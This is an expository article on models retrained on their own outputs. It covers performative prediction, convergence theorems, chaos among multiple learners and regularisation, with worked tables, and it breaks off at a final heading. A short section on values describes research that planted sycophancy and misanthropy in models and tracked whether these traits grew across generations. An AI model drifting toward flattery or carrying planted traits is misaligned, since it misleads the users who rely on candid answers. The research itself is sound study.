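# Fixed points and stability of models repeatedly retrained on their own outputs

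## What is a retraining loop, and what can it do in the long run?

A retraining loop is a cycle in which a machine-learning model affects the data later used to train its successor, because its use creates some of that data or changes what the data looks like. Developers retrain routinely because the world changes and models trained on old data become outdated. Over many rounds, the models may settle on one that further retraining doesn't change. They may also swing back and forth or drift without direction, or some tendency may grow stronger each round until something outside the loop stops it.

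Two bodies of research bear on which of these happens. Performative prediction studies models whose predictions change the thing they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of this field to 2020. Research on model collapse studies generative models that get worse over repeated rounds of training on generated text or images.

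One pass of the loop is called a round or, for generative models, a generation. The developer deploys the current model, or samples from it in the laboratory, and collects the resulting data, such as text, clicks, purchases or loan repayments. The developer may filter this data and mix in data from elsewhere before training the next model on it. The new model then replaces the old one, and the loop repeats.

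A model can affect training data in two ways. It may write the data itself, as when someone posts a chatbot's essay on a website and a crawler collects it for training. Or it may only influence the people or systems that produce the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe how a bank's credit model can do this: a prediction of high risk can bring a customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the default then enters the bank's records. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when some American school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate and give them extra help.

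When a model writes its own training data, its successor can, in the extreme case, learn from its output alone. If the data instead records how people respond to a model, it also reflects their income, taste or stubbornness, and that part of the data does not depend on the model. Chatbot logs mix the two, since they contain both the model's replies and users' reactions to them.

### Whether current models are in such loops

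Language models get most of their training text from the public web, which increasingly contains text written by models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 held text that a language model had generated or edited (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. It is lowest (11.6% of pages) on the best-connected sites, such as large platforms and international institutions, and highest (27.5%) on less connected small-business and personal sites.

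Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, though over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Both teams drew on Common Crawl and ran the Open Pangram detector. The gap probably arises because Pew reported the detector's flags uncorrected, while Visokay and colleagues modelled how often detectors miss machine text and how often they flag human text. Pew's restriction to English cannot explain it, because Visokay and colleagues find more model-written text in English than in other languages. Their method is better in principle, but it relies on benchmark texts to estimate what the detectors miss, so the true share is probably more uncertain than the narrow interval suggests.

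These pages reach new models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, lists Common Crawl text among the sources for the flagship model the company released in September. OpenAI filters that text for quality, so nobody outside the company can say what fraction of Astra's web data models wrote.

Developers also deliberately generate training data, called synthetic data. OpenAI lists three of Astra's predecessors, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as sources of Astra's synthetic data, along with specialised models that may write examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. In an undated document on privacy, OpenAI writes that it "increasingly" uses its own models to generate training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models alongside web text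 and private datasets. The card then describes post-training, the later stage that shapes an assistant's behaviour, separately, which suggests that some synthetic data goes into pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage.

There is less evidence on user feedback, though it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that chats and coding sessions may enter training when a user presses a thumbs button, reports a bug or has agreed to share data. Anthropic may also use data from its own employees' work with internal model versions. Asked whether it trained Astra on user interactions, OpenAI answers "No" for interactions with Astra itself and "Yes" for those with its other products, explaining that it "may use" conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. This is roughly what one would expect, since Astra had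 no public users yet and the conversations available for training it were mostly with its predecessors. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) write in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that providers commonly update deployed models on fresh preference data from users or from A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU summaries confirms that they must cover user data and synthetic data, but neither company's summary gives an amount for either, so the summaries don't show how strong these loops are. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, an evaluation by a research group in Dublin, criticizes Anthropic's summaries for describing training data as a whole "only on a high level".

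### The retraining map

To study the long run, we can represent a whole round of deployment, data collection and training as a retraining map, T, which takes the current model and returns the next one. Each round may pass on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as well as its data, or only its data. Astra is an example of the data-only kind. OpenAI states that it did not build Astra by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model, so whatever Astra takes from GPT-5.6 comes through the training set.

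A fixed point is a model m that T returns unchanged, so T(m) = m. The corresponding term in performative prediction is a performatively stable model, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

It is easiest to start at the population level, the idealised case of unlimited data and exact training, and to shrink the model to one number. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a video platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch a given video. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so the prediction itself adds to the watching. Say that a video earns *a* minutes on its own merits and that each predicted minute brings *b* minutes more. Training that minimises squared error returns the average of what it sees, so the next prediction is

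x(t+1) = a + b·x(t).

The number *b* is the feedback strength. With *a* = 1 and a first prediction of 0, the loop's behavior depends only on *b*. The last row of the table sets *a* = 0 for comparison.

| a | b | First rounds | Fixed point | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | converges to 2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 2/3 | converges to 2/3, overshooting on alternate sides |
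| 1 | −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | alternates between 0 and 1 for ever |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | −2 | runs away |
| 0 | 1 | stays at its starting value | every number | never moves |

A little algebra covers all the rows. A fixed point x\* must satisfy x\* = a + b·x\*, which gives x\* = a/(1 − b) as long as b is not 1. Subtracting that equation from the update rule leaves

x(t+1) − x\* = b·(x(t) − x\*),

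so each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by *b*. If *b* lies strictly between −1 and 1, the distance dies away and the fixed point is attracting: nearby models return to it after a disturbance.

With b = 0.5, the loop settles at a prediction of 2 minutes. That prediction is exactly correct, but the prediction itself causes one of the two minutes. Hardt calls this kind of feedback self-fulfilling.

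Negative *b* means self-negating feedback, and his example is traffic forecasts. Let x be the delay that an app predicts on a back road, and let b = −1/2. If the app predicts no delay, many drivers take the road and the delay is 1. If it then predicts 1, some of them stay away and the delay falls to 0.5. The forecasts alternate above and below 2/3, getting closer each time. At b = −1 the drivers react so strongly that the forecast is always wrong by the same amount. A loop that starts at the fixed point, 1/2, stays there, but from anywhere else the forecasts alternate between two values on either side of it and never get closer.

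At b = 1.5 there is also a fixed point, at −2, but the value moves away from it with each retraining. The distance starts at 2 and grows to 3, then 4.5, then 6.75.

A fixed point is neutral if it neither corrects nor amplifies a disturbance. When a = 0 and b = 1, every number is a neutral fixed point, so if x is moved from 3 to 5, it stays at 5. If a is changed back to 1 while b stays at 1, all of these fixed points disappear, because x increases by 1 every round.

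The loop converges at b = 0.5 because its map is a contraction, meaning that each step multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor below 1. A run started at 10 goes 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, and its distance from a run started at 0 shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5 to 1.25. A contraction cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. Every run converges to the same point, wherever it starts. Most guarantees that a retraining loop will settle are proofs that some retraining map is a contraction.

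If a loop does not contract, its starting point can permanently affect where it ends up. Real quantities have limits, so suppose that x cannot go above 10 or below −10, and keep a = 1 and b = 1.5. A loop that starts at 0 now rises to 10 and stays there. One that starts at −3 falls to −3.5, then −4.25, and eventually reaches −10. Both ends are attracting fixed points, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting models that end up there. The old fixed point at −2 is the boundary between the two basins, so a small difference between starting models near −2 can change which end the loop reaches.

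### Why a model fed only its own text stands still

At the population level, a language model's loop can be simpler than a watch-time forecast's, although the model looks far more complicated. The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which penalises the model at each word by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose that after a certain phrase the training text continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 gets a small penalty on most examples and a large one on the rest, for an average penalty of 0.76. The average is 0.69 if the model gives "tea" 0.5, and 0.61, the lowest possible, if it gives "tea" 0.7. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data.

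With unlimited data and exact training, the new model matches the distribution of its training data. If that data is the old model's own output, and the old model writes "tea" 70% of the time, the new one learns a probability of 0.7. Hardt states the general result that under pure self-consumption, "the population model does not move". This is the row of the table with a = 0 and b = 1. Every language model is then a neutral fixed point of its own loop, however good or bad it is.

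When the training sample is finite, sampling error moves the model away from where it started. If the developer draws only ten continuations, the share of "tea" among them will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.14, and the next model learns that share instead of 0.7. With a thousand draws, the typical error is about 0.014. At b = 1 nothing corrects these errors, so they accumulate. In the linear example, a hundred rounds of independent errors leave x about ten times as far off as a single round does. At b = 0.5 each error halves every round, and x stays near its fixed point, at a typical distance only slightly larger than one round's error.

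Some errors are also irreversible. Ten draws have about a 3% chance of containing no "coffee", and a model trained on such a sample gives the word no probability in that context, so none of its successors can recover it from generated text. Researchers include this kind of loss in what they call model collapse. Actual training adds other errors, for instance when the developer samples with settings that favour likely words, and those errors can all be in the same direction.

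### What this has to do with values

The same reasoning applies to a model's values, meaning here the stable tendencies in what it recommends, refuses and prefers, as far as its behaviour shows them. In the watch-time example, the term *a* ties the loop to something outside the model, the merits of the video. Without that outside reference, the arithmetic doesn't distinguish tendencies worth keeping from others. A flattering model and a candid one are both fixed points of exact training on their own output. Sampling noise may erode a tendency that shows up rarely, even one the developer cares about, such as refusing an unusual kind of dangerous request. If people or reward models choose which outputs to keep, or if the training method overshoots, a slight leaning in the first model may grow with each generation.

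Roe and colleagues planted traits such as sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism in language models, then trained successive models on their predecessors' output. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew reliably only when each round started from the previous round's weights and trained the model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model.

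## When is retraining on data the model has influenced guaranteed to settle?

In the watch-time example, the feedback strength *b* alone decides whether the loop settles. A credit model or a recommender has many parameters and learns from records with many features, so no single *b* describes its loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) combines three constants into a substitute for *b* that works in any number of dimensions. It proves that retraining settles whenever this combined value is below 1. Much of the later work refines this theorem or loosens its assumptions.

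### The framework

The distribution map D takes a model with parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. For a bank, D(θ) is the mix of applicants and repayments that results when the bank lends according to θ. The developer generally doesn't know D, and can only deploy a model and collect the resulting data. Perdomo and colleagues assume that D never changes, so deploying the same model in two different years produces the same distribution of data.

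Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

This is hard to minimise directly, because changing θ changes the predictions and the test data together. Retraining sidesteps the difficulty by holding the data still: the developer picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data from D(θ). Call this best response G(θ). Repeating the step gives

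θ(t+1) = G(θ(t)),

a procedure that Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation. G is the retraining map, and a performatively stable model is a fixed point of it, θ\* = G(θ\*). (A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk, which is a separate question.)

The theorem needs a limit on how strongly the data reacts to the model. To measure the reaction, Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein-1 distance. Picture two distributions as two heaps of earth. The distance between them is the smallest average distance over which one would have to carry the earth to turn one heap into the other. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

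distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. In their credit-scoring simulation, for instance, applicants shift the features that they can change by ε times the weight that the model puts on them, so ε sets how hard people try to please the model.

The other two constants describe the loss. The loss is β-smooth if its slope with respect to θ changes by at most β when either θ or the data point moves by one unit. It is γ-strongly convex if its slope rises by at least γ for each unit that θ increases. Such a loss is bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches and exactly one lowest point. The squared error (y − θ)² has β = γ = 2.

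### The theorem and its proof

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, then for any two models

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges from any starting model to a single stable one. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. Shrinking that distance more than a hundredfold takes seven rounds with a factor of 0.5 and 44 rounds with a factor of 0.9.

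The proof asks how far the best response can move when the deployed model changes from θ′ to θ.

1. Start with G(θ′), the best model for the data that θ′ brings about. It sits at the bottom of the bowl for that data, so the average slope of the loss there is zero.
2. Now switch to the data that θ brings about, and keep the model G(θ′). The data has moved by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. The slope at G(θ′) is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
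3. On the new data, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the new lowest point, which is G(θ). A slope of at most βε‖θ − θ′‖ means that G(θ) lies within (βε/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ of G(θ′). This is the inequality above.
4. If εβ/γ is below 1, G is a contraction. Each retraining then moves the model less far than the previous one by at least that factor, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the models approach a limit, which G leaves unchanged. As in the one-number case, a contraction cannot have a second fixed point. Setting θ′ = θ\* in the inequality gives the rate.

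The published proof uses inequalities instead of step 1's zero slope to cover cases where the best model lies at the edge of the permitted range.

The loop is guaranteed to settle if β·ε, which measures how strongly the shifted data pushes the next model, is smaller than γ, which measures how firmly the loss holds that model in place. Collecting more data per round does not relax this condition, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

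### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability with a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The model predicts 1/2 + θX and trains on squared error, so θ follows the watch-time rule with *a* = μ and *b* = ε:

θ(t+1) = μ + ε·θ(t).

In this example, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, and retraining starts from θ = 0, a model that always predicts even odds. The table shows the case X = +1.

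| Round | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once deployed | Distance of θ from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2667 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.0667 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.7625 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.7625 | 0.7656 | 0.0042 |
| limit | 0.2667 | 0.7667 | 0.7667 | 0 |

The limit is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.75. Because β equals γ for this loss, the factor in the theorem is ε = 0.25, and the distance to the limit does fall to a quarter of its previous value each round. Every model before the limit is out of date as soon as the developer deploys it, because it describes how the coin behaved under the previous model.

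### What goes wrong without each assumption

For each assumption in the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues construct a loop that fails to settle without it.

In the simplest case where retraining never settles, the outcome jumps as the prediction changes. The model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. For example, suppose a school helps every pupil whose predicted risk of failing is at least 1/2, help always works, and pupils without help always fail. If the model predicts 1, the pupils get help and pass. The next model learns to predict 0, so nobody gets help and the pupils fail. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No stable prediction exists, because every prediction causes an outcome that differs from it. No finite ε works here, because an arbitrarily small change in the prediction around 1/2 can flip the outcome.

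When the loss has no curvature, even a tiny reaction of the data to the model can make retraining cycle. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome y equal εθ, and let the loss be βyθ, which is linear in θ. If the deployed θ is positive, the loss slopes upward and retraining picks θ = −1. Then y is negative, the loss slopes downward, and retraining picks θ = 1. The loop alternates between 1 and −1 from every starting point except 0, for every ε above zero. Adding a penalty (λ/2)θ², which developers usually do to stop a model from fitting noise, can prevent the cycle. Retraining then picks −(εβ/λ)θ, limited to the range from −1 to 1, so the loop settles at 0 if λ is larger than εβ. With λ = 2εβ, a loop that starts at 1 goes to −0.5, 0.25, −0.125.

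A strongly convex loss can still have a kink where its slope jumps, which violates smoothness. One example adds a steep kinked term to a gently curved convex term. With ε = 0.1 and a starting point of 2, retraining alternates between −5 and 2 forever.

In the last case, the loss is well-behaved but ε is at least γ/β. With squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ, retraining follows the same linear loop as before, with *b* = ε, so it never settles if ε is 1 or more.

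A stable model can exist even when retraining doesn't reach it. Perdomo and colleagues show that one exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters stay within a closed and bounded range, and ε is finite, however large. The straight-line loss above has a stable model at 0, but retraining jumps past it.

These examples are worst cases, so a particular loop may settle even if it doesn't meet the condition. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated credit scoring with records of 18,357 loan applicants, who could adjust three of their ten features to look safer. Only the smallest ε they tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. Retraining also settled within a few rounds for other small values, and failed to settle only for large ones.

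### Partial training and limited data

Developers often update a model a little instead of solving for the best one. Perdomo and colleagues represent this as repeated gradient descent, in which each round takes one step of size η down the slope of the loss on the newest data and then deploys the result. They prove that this also converges, but under a stricter condition. For very small steps, ε must be below γ/(β + γ), which is half of γ/β when β = γ. They left open whether gradient descent needs the stricter condition or whether it only comes from their method of proof.

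In the linear loop, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − 2η(1 − b), so small enough steps settle for every *b* below 1, including *b* = −1, where full retraining alternates forever. The loop with the straight-line loss above also settles under small steps. If ηβε = 0.1, it goes 1, 0.9, 0.81 and on towards 0. Partial training damps a loop that overshoots, but it only slows the divergence of a self-fulfilling loop with *b* above 1.

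With a finite sample each round, retraining can't settle exactly on the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues show that, with enough data and ε below γ/(2β), it very probably comes within a chosen distance δ of that model and stays there. The required sample size grows like 1/(εδ) raised to the power m, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. For ten-dimensional records, halving δ takes about a thousand times as much data.

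### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the loss has several equally good minima, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) lets the data distribution D depend on the prediction function f, because the world usually reacts to a model's predictions, not its parameters. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, rather than in the parameters. Squared error meets this condition even when a deep network makes the prediction. The paper also requires the slope of the loss to stay below some maximum M.

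In exchange they need a stricter limit on how the data reacts. They replace the earth mover's distance with the χ² divergence, which sums the squared differences between two sets of probabilities, each divided by the probability from one of the sets. The divergence is infinite if one model brings about a kind of data that never occurs under the other, so deployment may change how common each kind of data is but may not create new kinds. A constant C also limits how much rarer any part of the original population can become. Under these conditions each round multiplies the distance between prediction functions by at most √(Cε)·M/γ.

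This holds in full when any blend of two available prediction functions is also available, which is generally not true of networks of a fixed size. For such networks trained with squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues show that the loop settles into a neighbourhood of a stable predictor if twice the factor is below 1. The neighbourhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the ideal predictor. Replacing the χ² condition with its earth mover's version would lose the guarantee, because they construct a loop that meets that version, with ε as small as one likes, and still switches between two models forever.

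They tested the result on loan data, using a network with six hidden units and simulated applicants who redraw their changeable features at random if the model is likely to reject them. When a setting called δ is high, this redrawing depends only slightly on the model. The theory guarantees that networks settle for δ above about 0.67, and they did settle at 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.1 and 0.4, the theory doesn't determine whether they settle. So the evidence for neural networks comes from a very small network and a simulated population designed to fit the theorem.

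### How much faster could a loop settle?

The coin loop shrinks its distance to the fixed point by exactly the factor in the theorem, so no proof can guarantee faster convergence for full retraining on the latest data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that the bounds are tight in both the original theorem and a sharper neural-network version that drops the constant C.

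A developer who wants a better guarantee has to change the procedure, for example by keeping data from earlier rounds. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that if each round trains on an equal mix of data from the last two deployments, convergence extends from strengths below 1 to strengths below 2/√3, or about 1.155, when deployment hardly changes the make-up of the population. They also prove that, for some loops in the original framework, no weighting of past rounds can multiply the distance by less than εβ/(2γ) per round, which is half the usual factor.

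In the linear loop, averaging the last two rounds helps when they err in opposite directions, because the errors partly cancel. With a = 1 and b = −1, full retraining alternates between 0 and 1, while averaging gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and settles at 1/2. In a self-fulfilling loop, both rounds err in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. With b = 1.1, averaging two rounds still multiplies the distance from the fixed point by about 1.07 each time. Khorsandi and colleagues guarantee convergence only to some stable model, and if predictions have an upper and a lower limit, a model that predicts one of those limits can be stable. The 1.155 figure therefore doesn't mean that a self-fulfilling loop is safe.

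In credit-scoring simulations, averaging two rounds nearly halved the change in loss caused by each deployment, and the advantage persisted after 50 rounds. Longer windows helped further but by less and less, while the time and memory needed grew in proportion to the window.

### How sure can one be of the stable point?

A developer who has retrained a few times on limited data may want to know where the loop is heading and how precisely the current model estimates that point. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute confidence regions, which are ranges that contain the true value in, say, 95% of repetitions. It extends a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Li and others, which Gao and colleagues describe as giving the first complete method of this kind. The earlier paper covered full retraining, and the new one adds repeated gradient descent and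 an application to language models.

The difficulty is that each model inherits part of its predecessor's sampling error, as in the linear loop. For a single parameter with local feedback strength b and sampling variance σ² in each round, the variance follows

V(t+1) = b²·V(t) + σ²,

and levels off at σ²/(1 − b²). The general formula has the same form, with a matrix of feedback strengths in place of b. An analyst who treats each round as a fresh estimate leaves out the b² term and reports too much certainty. To cover the stable point as well as the current round's target, Gao and colleagues widen the region by the largest distance that the loop could still have to travel, which they take from the contraction theorem.

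They simulated each setting 10,000 times and counted how often nominal 95% regions contained the stable point. The first two columns cover an invented lending market where higher interest rates drive away safe borrowers, and the third covers the language-model application.

| | Lending, weak feedback | Lending, strong feedback | Language-model router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local feedback strength | 0.008 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
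| Train once and stop | 82.0% | 4.4% | 84.9% |
| Retrain, ignore inherited error | 95.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |
| Retrain, count inherited error | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |

Stopping after one round is a bad mistake when feedback is strong, because it gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Ignoring inherited error matters much less, and only when feedback is strong. Coverage is above 95% because Gao and colleagues widen their intervals for safety.

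They present the router as a case of a "self-evolving" system, whose current model helps to generate and select its own future training data. The language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, can answer a question in a fast mode or a slow one, and a small logistic model with five input features chooses between them. For each question, the router samples a mode five times, and the language model writes an answer each time. A fixed score rewards correct answers and penalizes length. The mode of the best-scoring answer becomes the label on which the router trains next. The router influences its own labels because a mode it picks more often has more chances to produce the best-scoring answer.

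At the stable point, the router chose the slow mode 53% of the time, up from 50%, and 56% of the time on mathematical word problems. The average score rose from 0.483 to 0.500. The worst-case bound on the remaining distance to the stable point took 55 rounds to fall below 0.001, although the feedback measured near that point was weak enough to shrink an error about fifteenfold per round. The guarantee was similarly loose in the credit simulation.

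The experiment keeps Qwen frozen and trains only a logistic regression. A penalty on large weights makes the regression's loss strongly convex, so the theorem applies. But the result is about five numbers that steer Qwen, so it gives little evidence about a language model that trains on its own answers.

### What a large language model breaks

A language model's loss, like that of any neural network, is not strongly convex in its parameters, and the version of the condition in terms of predictions fails too. If the predictions are probabilities, the loss has no steepest slope M, because the cross-entropy penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for the observed word approaches zero. If they are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, the slope has a maximum, but the loss flattens out as the model becomes nearly certain, so no γ above zero satisfies the condition.

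The theorem also assumes that each new model exactly minimizes the loss on the newest data. Developers stop training long before reaching an exact minimum. When they continue from the previous weights, the next model depends on its predecessor directly as well as through the data, so two models trained on identical data can end up different. When they start afresh with a new architecture, as they may for a new flagship model, the distance ‖θ − θ′‖ is no longer meaningful, though one can still compare the two models' predictions.

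The basic framework also leaves out memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the environment responds to each model "as if it were the first model deployed". On the web, pages that one model wrote stay online after its successor replaces it, so a crawl contains the output of many generations. In 2022 Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extended the theory to populations that carry over their state from one round to the next, which fits the web better. According to Khorsandi and colleagues, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proved convergence to a stable pair of model and population, again provided that the population responds smoothly. The result still requires a well-behaved loss.

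Even with an ideal loss and exact training, a model that learns only from its own output cannot satisfy the condition ε < γ/β. At the population level, retraining leaves its parameters unchanged, so G(θ) = θ. The theorem's inequality then becomes ‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)·‖θ − θ′‖, which requires εβ/γ to be at least 1. The guarantee therefore needs some data that doesn't depend on the model, and the amount depends on how the developer mixes generated text with other data.

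The theorem can apply unchanged to the small components around a language model, such as a router, a simple filter or a linear scoring model. For the language model itself, only the local analysis carries over. If training maps similar models to similar successors, a matrix of feedback strengths still describes the loop near a fixed point, and the loop recovers from a small disturbance if the matrix shrinks that disturbance over repeated rounds. Gao and colleagues show how to estimate the matrix without knowing the distribution map, by deploying copies of the model that each have one parameter slightly changed and observing how the data changes. This takes one extra deployment per parameter, which is easy for five parameters but infeasible for billions. A developer could still change one tendency at a time, such as how readily the model agrees with its user, and measure how much of the change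 remains after a round of retraining.

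## What happens when the model's influence on its data is strong?

Ordinary retraining moves away from its fixed point when the absolute value of the feedback strength *b* is greater than 1. If *b* is positive, the forecasts keep moving away in the same direction, as in the earlier example with b = 1.5. If *b* is negative, each forecast overshoots the fixed point by more than the previous one. With a = 1 and b = −1.5, the fixed point is 0.4, and forecasts that start at 0 go to 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625. If the delay on the back road can only lie between 0 and 1, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 1 forever.

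The weak-influence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover such loops. It also doesn't cover loops in which people act on a cutoff, for example when a doctor treats every patient above a certain predicted risk.

### Several learners and chaos

Influence also adds up when several organisations predict the same thing. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, give the example of hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. In their model, n learners predict one outcome from the same features x. Each learner has a list of weights w, which are never negative and add up to 1. The outcome is

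y = (w₀ − λ₁w₁ − … − λₙwₙ)·x + noise,

where w₀ describes how the outcome would depend on the features if nobody predicted it, and λᵢ is the influence of learner i. The minus signs make the feedback self-negating: the more weight the learners put on a feature, the less it helps to predict the outcome. One can picture funds that all trade on the same signal until it stops being profitable. The sum of the λs is the collective influence, L.

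In each round, every learner raises the weights whose increase would have reduced its error on the latest data, lowers the others, and rescales them all to add up to 1. The learning rate η sets how large these changes are. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, all the learners converge to a stable point if the learning rates are small enough for the given influences.

To study faster learning, they take two features and let all learners start with the same model and use the same learning rate. The models then stay identical, so a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all. The update is simplest in terms of the log-odds of p, which is log(p/(1 − p)):

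next log-odds = current log-odds − k·(p − p\*),

where p\* is the stable weight and k is proportional to η(1 + L). In the example that Piliouras and Yu simulate, p\* is 0.7 and k is 20η(1 + L). The table applies this rule with L = 14.

| Learning rate | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.528 | 0.652 | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.998 | 0.838 | 0.394 | 0.985 | 0.472 | 0.52 |
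| 0.05 | 0.201 | 0.998 | 0.837 | 0.396 | 0.984 | 0.468 | 0.36 |

Near 0.7, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 0.21k. That factor is 0.37 at the lower learning rate, so the weight settles. At the higher rate the factor is −2.15, so the weight overshoots 0.7 and lands further away on the other side. The weight can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so it keeps bouncing around within that range. The last two rows start only 0.001 apart and are 0.16 apart by round 17.

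Piliouras and Yu use "chaos" in a sense that goes back to the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A loop is chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points from which any two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly separate by at least some fixed distance. They prove that for any fixed learning rate, however small, the two-feature loop is chaotic once collective influence exceeds a certain level. Many learners with a little influence each can reach that level, as can a single learner with a lot. In the simulations, the erratic behaviour at L = 14 and η = 0.05 persisted when the learners estimated their errors from small samples.

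The theorem shows that some starting points behave chaotically, not that most do, and its proof covers only learners that move in step. The instability is easier to establish. With η = 0.01, the stable point in this example starts to repel nearby models once L passes about 47, so learners who rely on small updates must keep shrinking them as their joint influence grows. Smaller updates can't stabilize a self-fulfilling loop with *b* above 1, which needs a different remedy.

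### A penalty on large predictions

Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make a self-fulfilling loop settle, however strong the feedback. He starts from the assumption that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. In the watch-time example, it is the merit of each video. Let s be the signal for one video, α its strength and x the platform's current prediction. The average watch time is then

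m = αs + b·x.

The next model picks a prediction p for this video. Its average squared error is (p − m)² plus a constant that doesn't depend on p. Hardt adds a penalty δp², so training minimises (p − m)² + δp². The slope of this expression is 2(p − m) + 2δp, which is zero at p = m/(1 + δ). The next prediction is therefore

x(t+1) = (αs + b·x(t)) / (1 + δ).

This result holds even if the platform shows some videos far more often than others, because training finds the best prediction for each video separately. The platform must still show every video sometimes, or there would be no data on some of them.

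Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives the fixed point αs/(1 + δ − b). Each round multiplies the distance from this point by b/(1 + δ), so the penalty δ weakens the feedback. The loop converges if |b| < 1 + δ, which for positive b means δ > b − 1.

Suppose α = 1 and b = 3. Video A has a merit of 8 minutes and video B a merit of 4, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 7 for B.

| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 6 | B, δ = 6 |
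|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 1.14 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 32 | 79 | 1.63 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 104 | 241 | 1.84 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 320 | 727 | 1.93 | 1.20 |
| long run | runs away | runs away | 2 | 1 |

Without the penalty, retraining never corrects the first model's mistake, and B stays ahead of A while both predictions grow without bound. With a penalty of δ = 6, the distance from the fixed point is multiplied by 3/7 each round. A overtakes B in round 3, and the predictions settle at a quarter of the signal.

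### What it means to recover the signal

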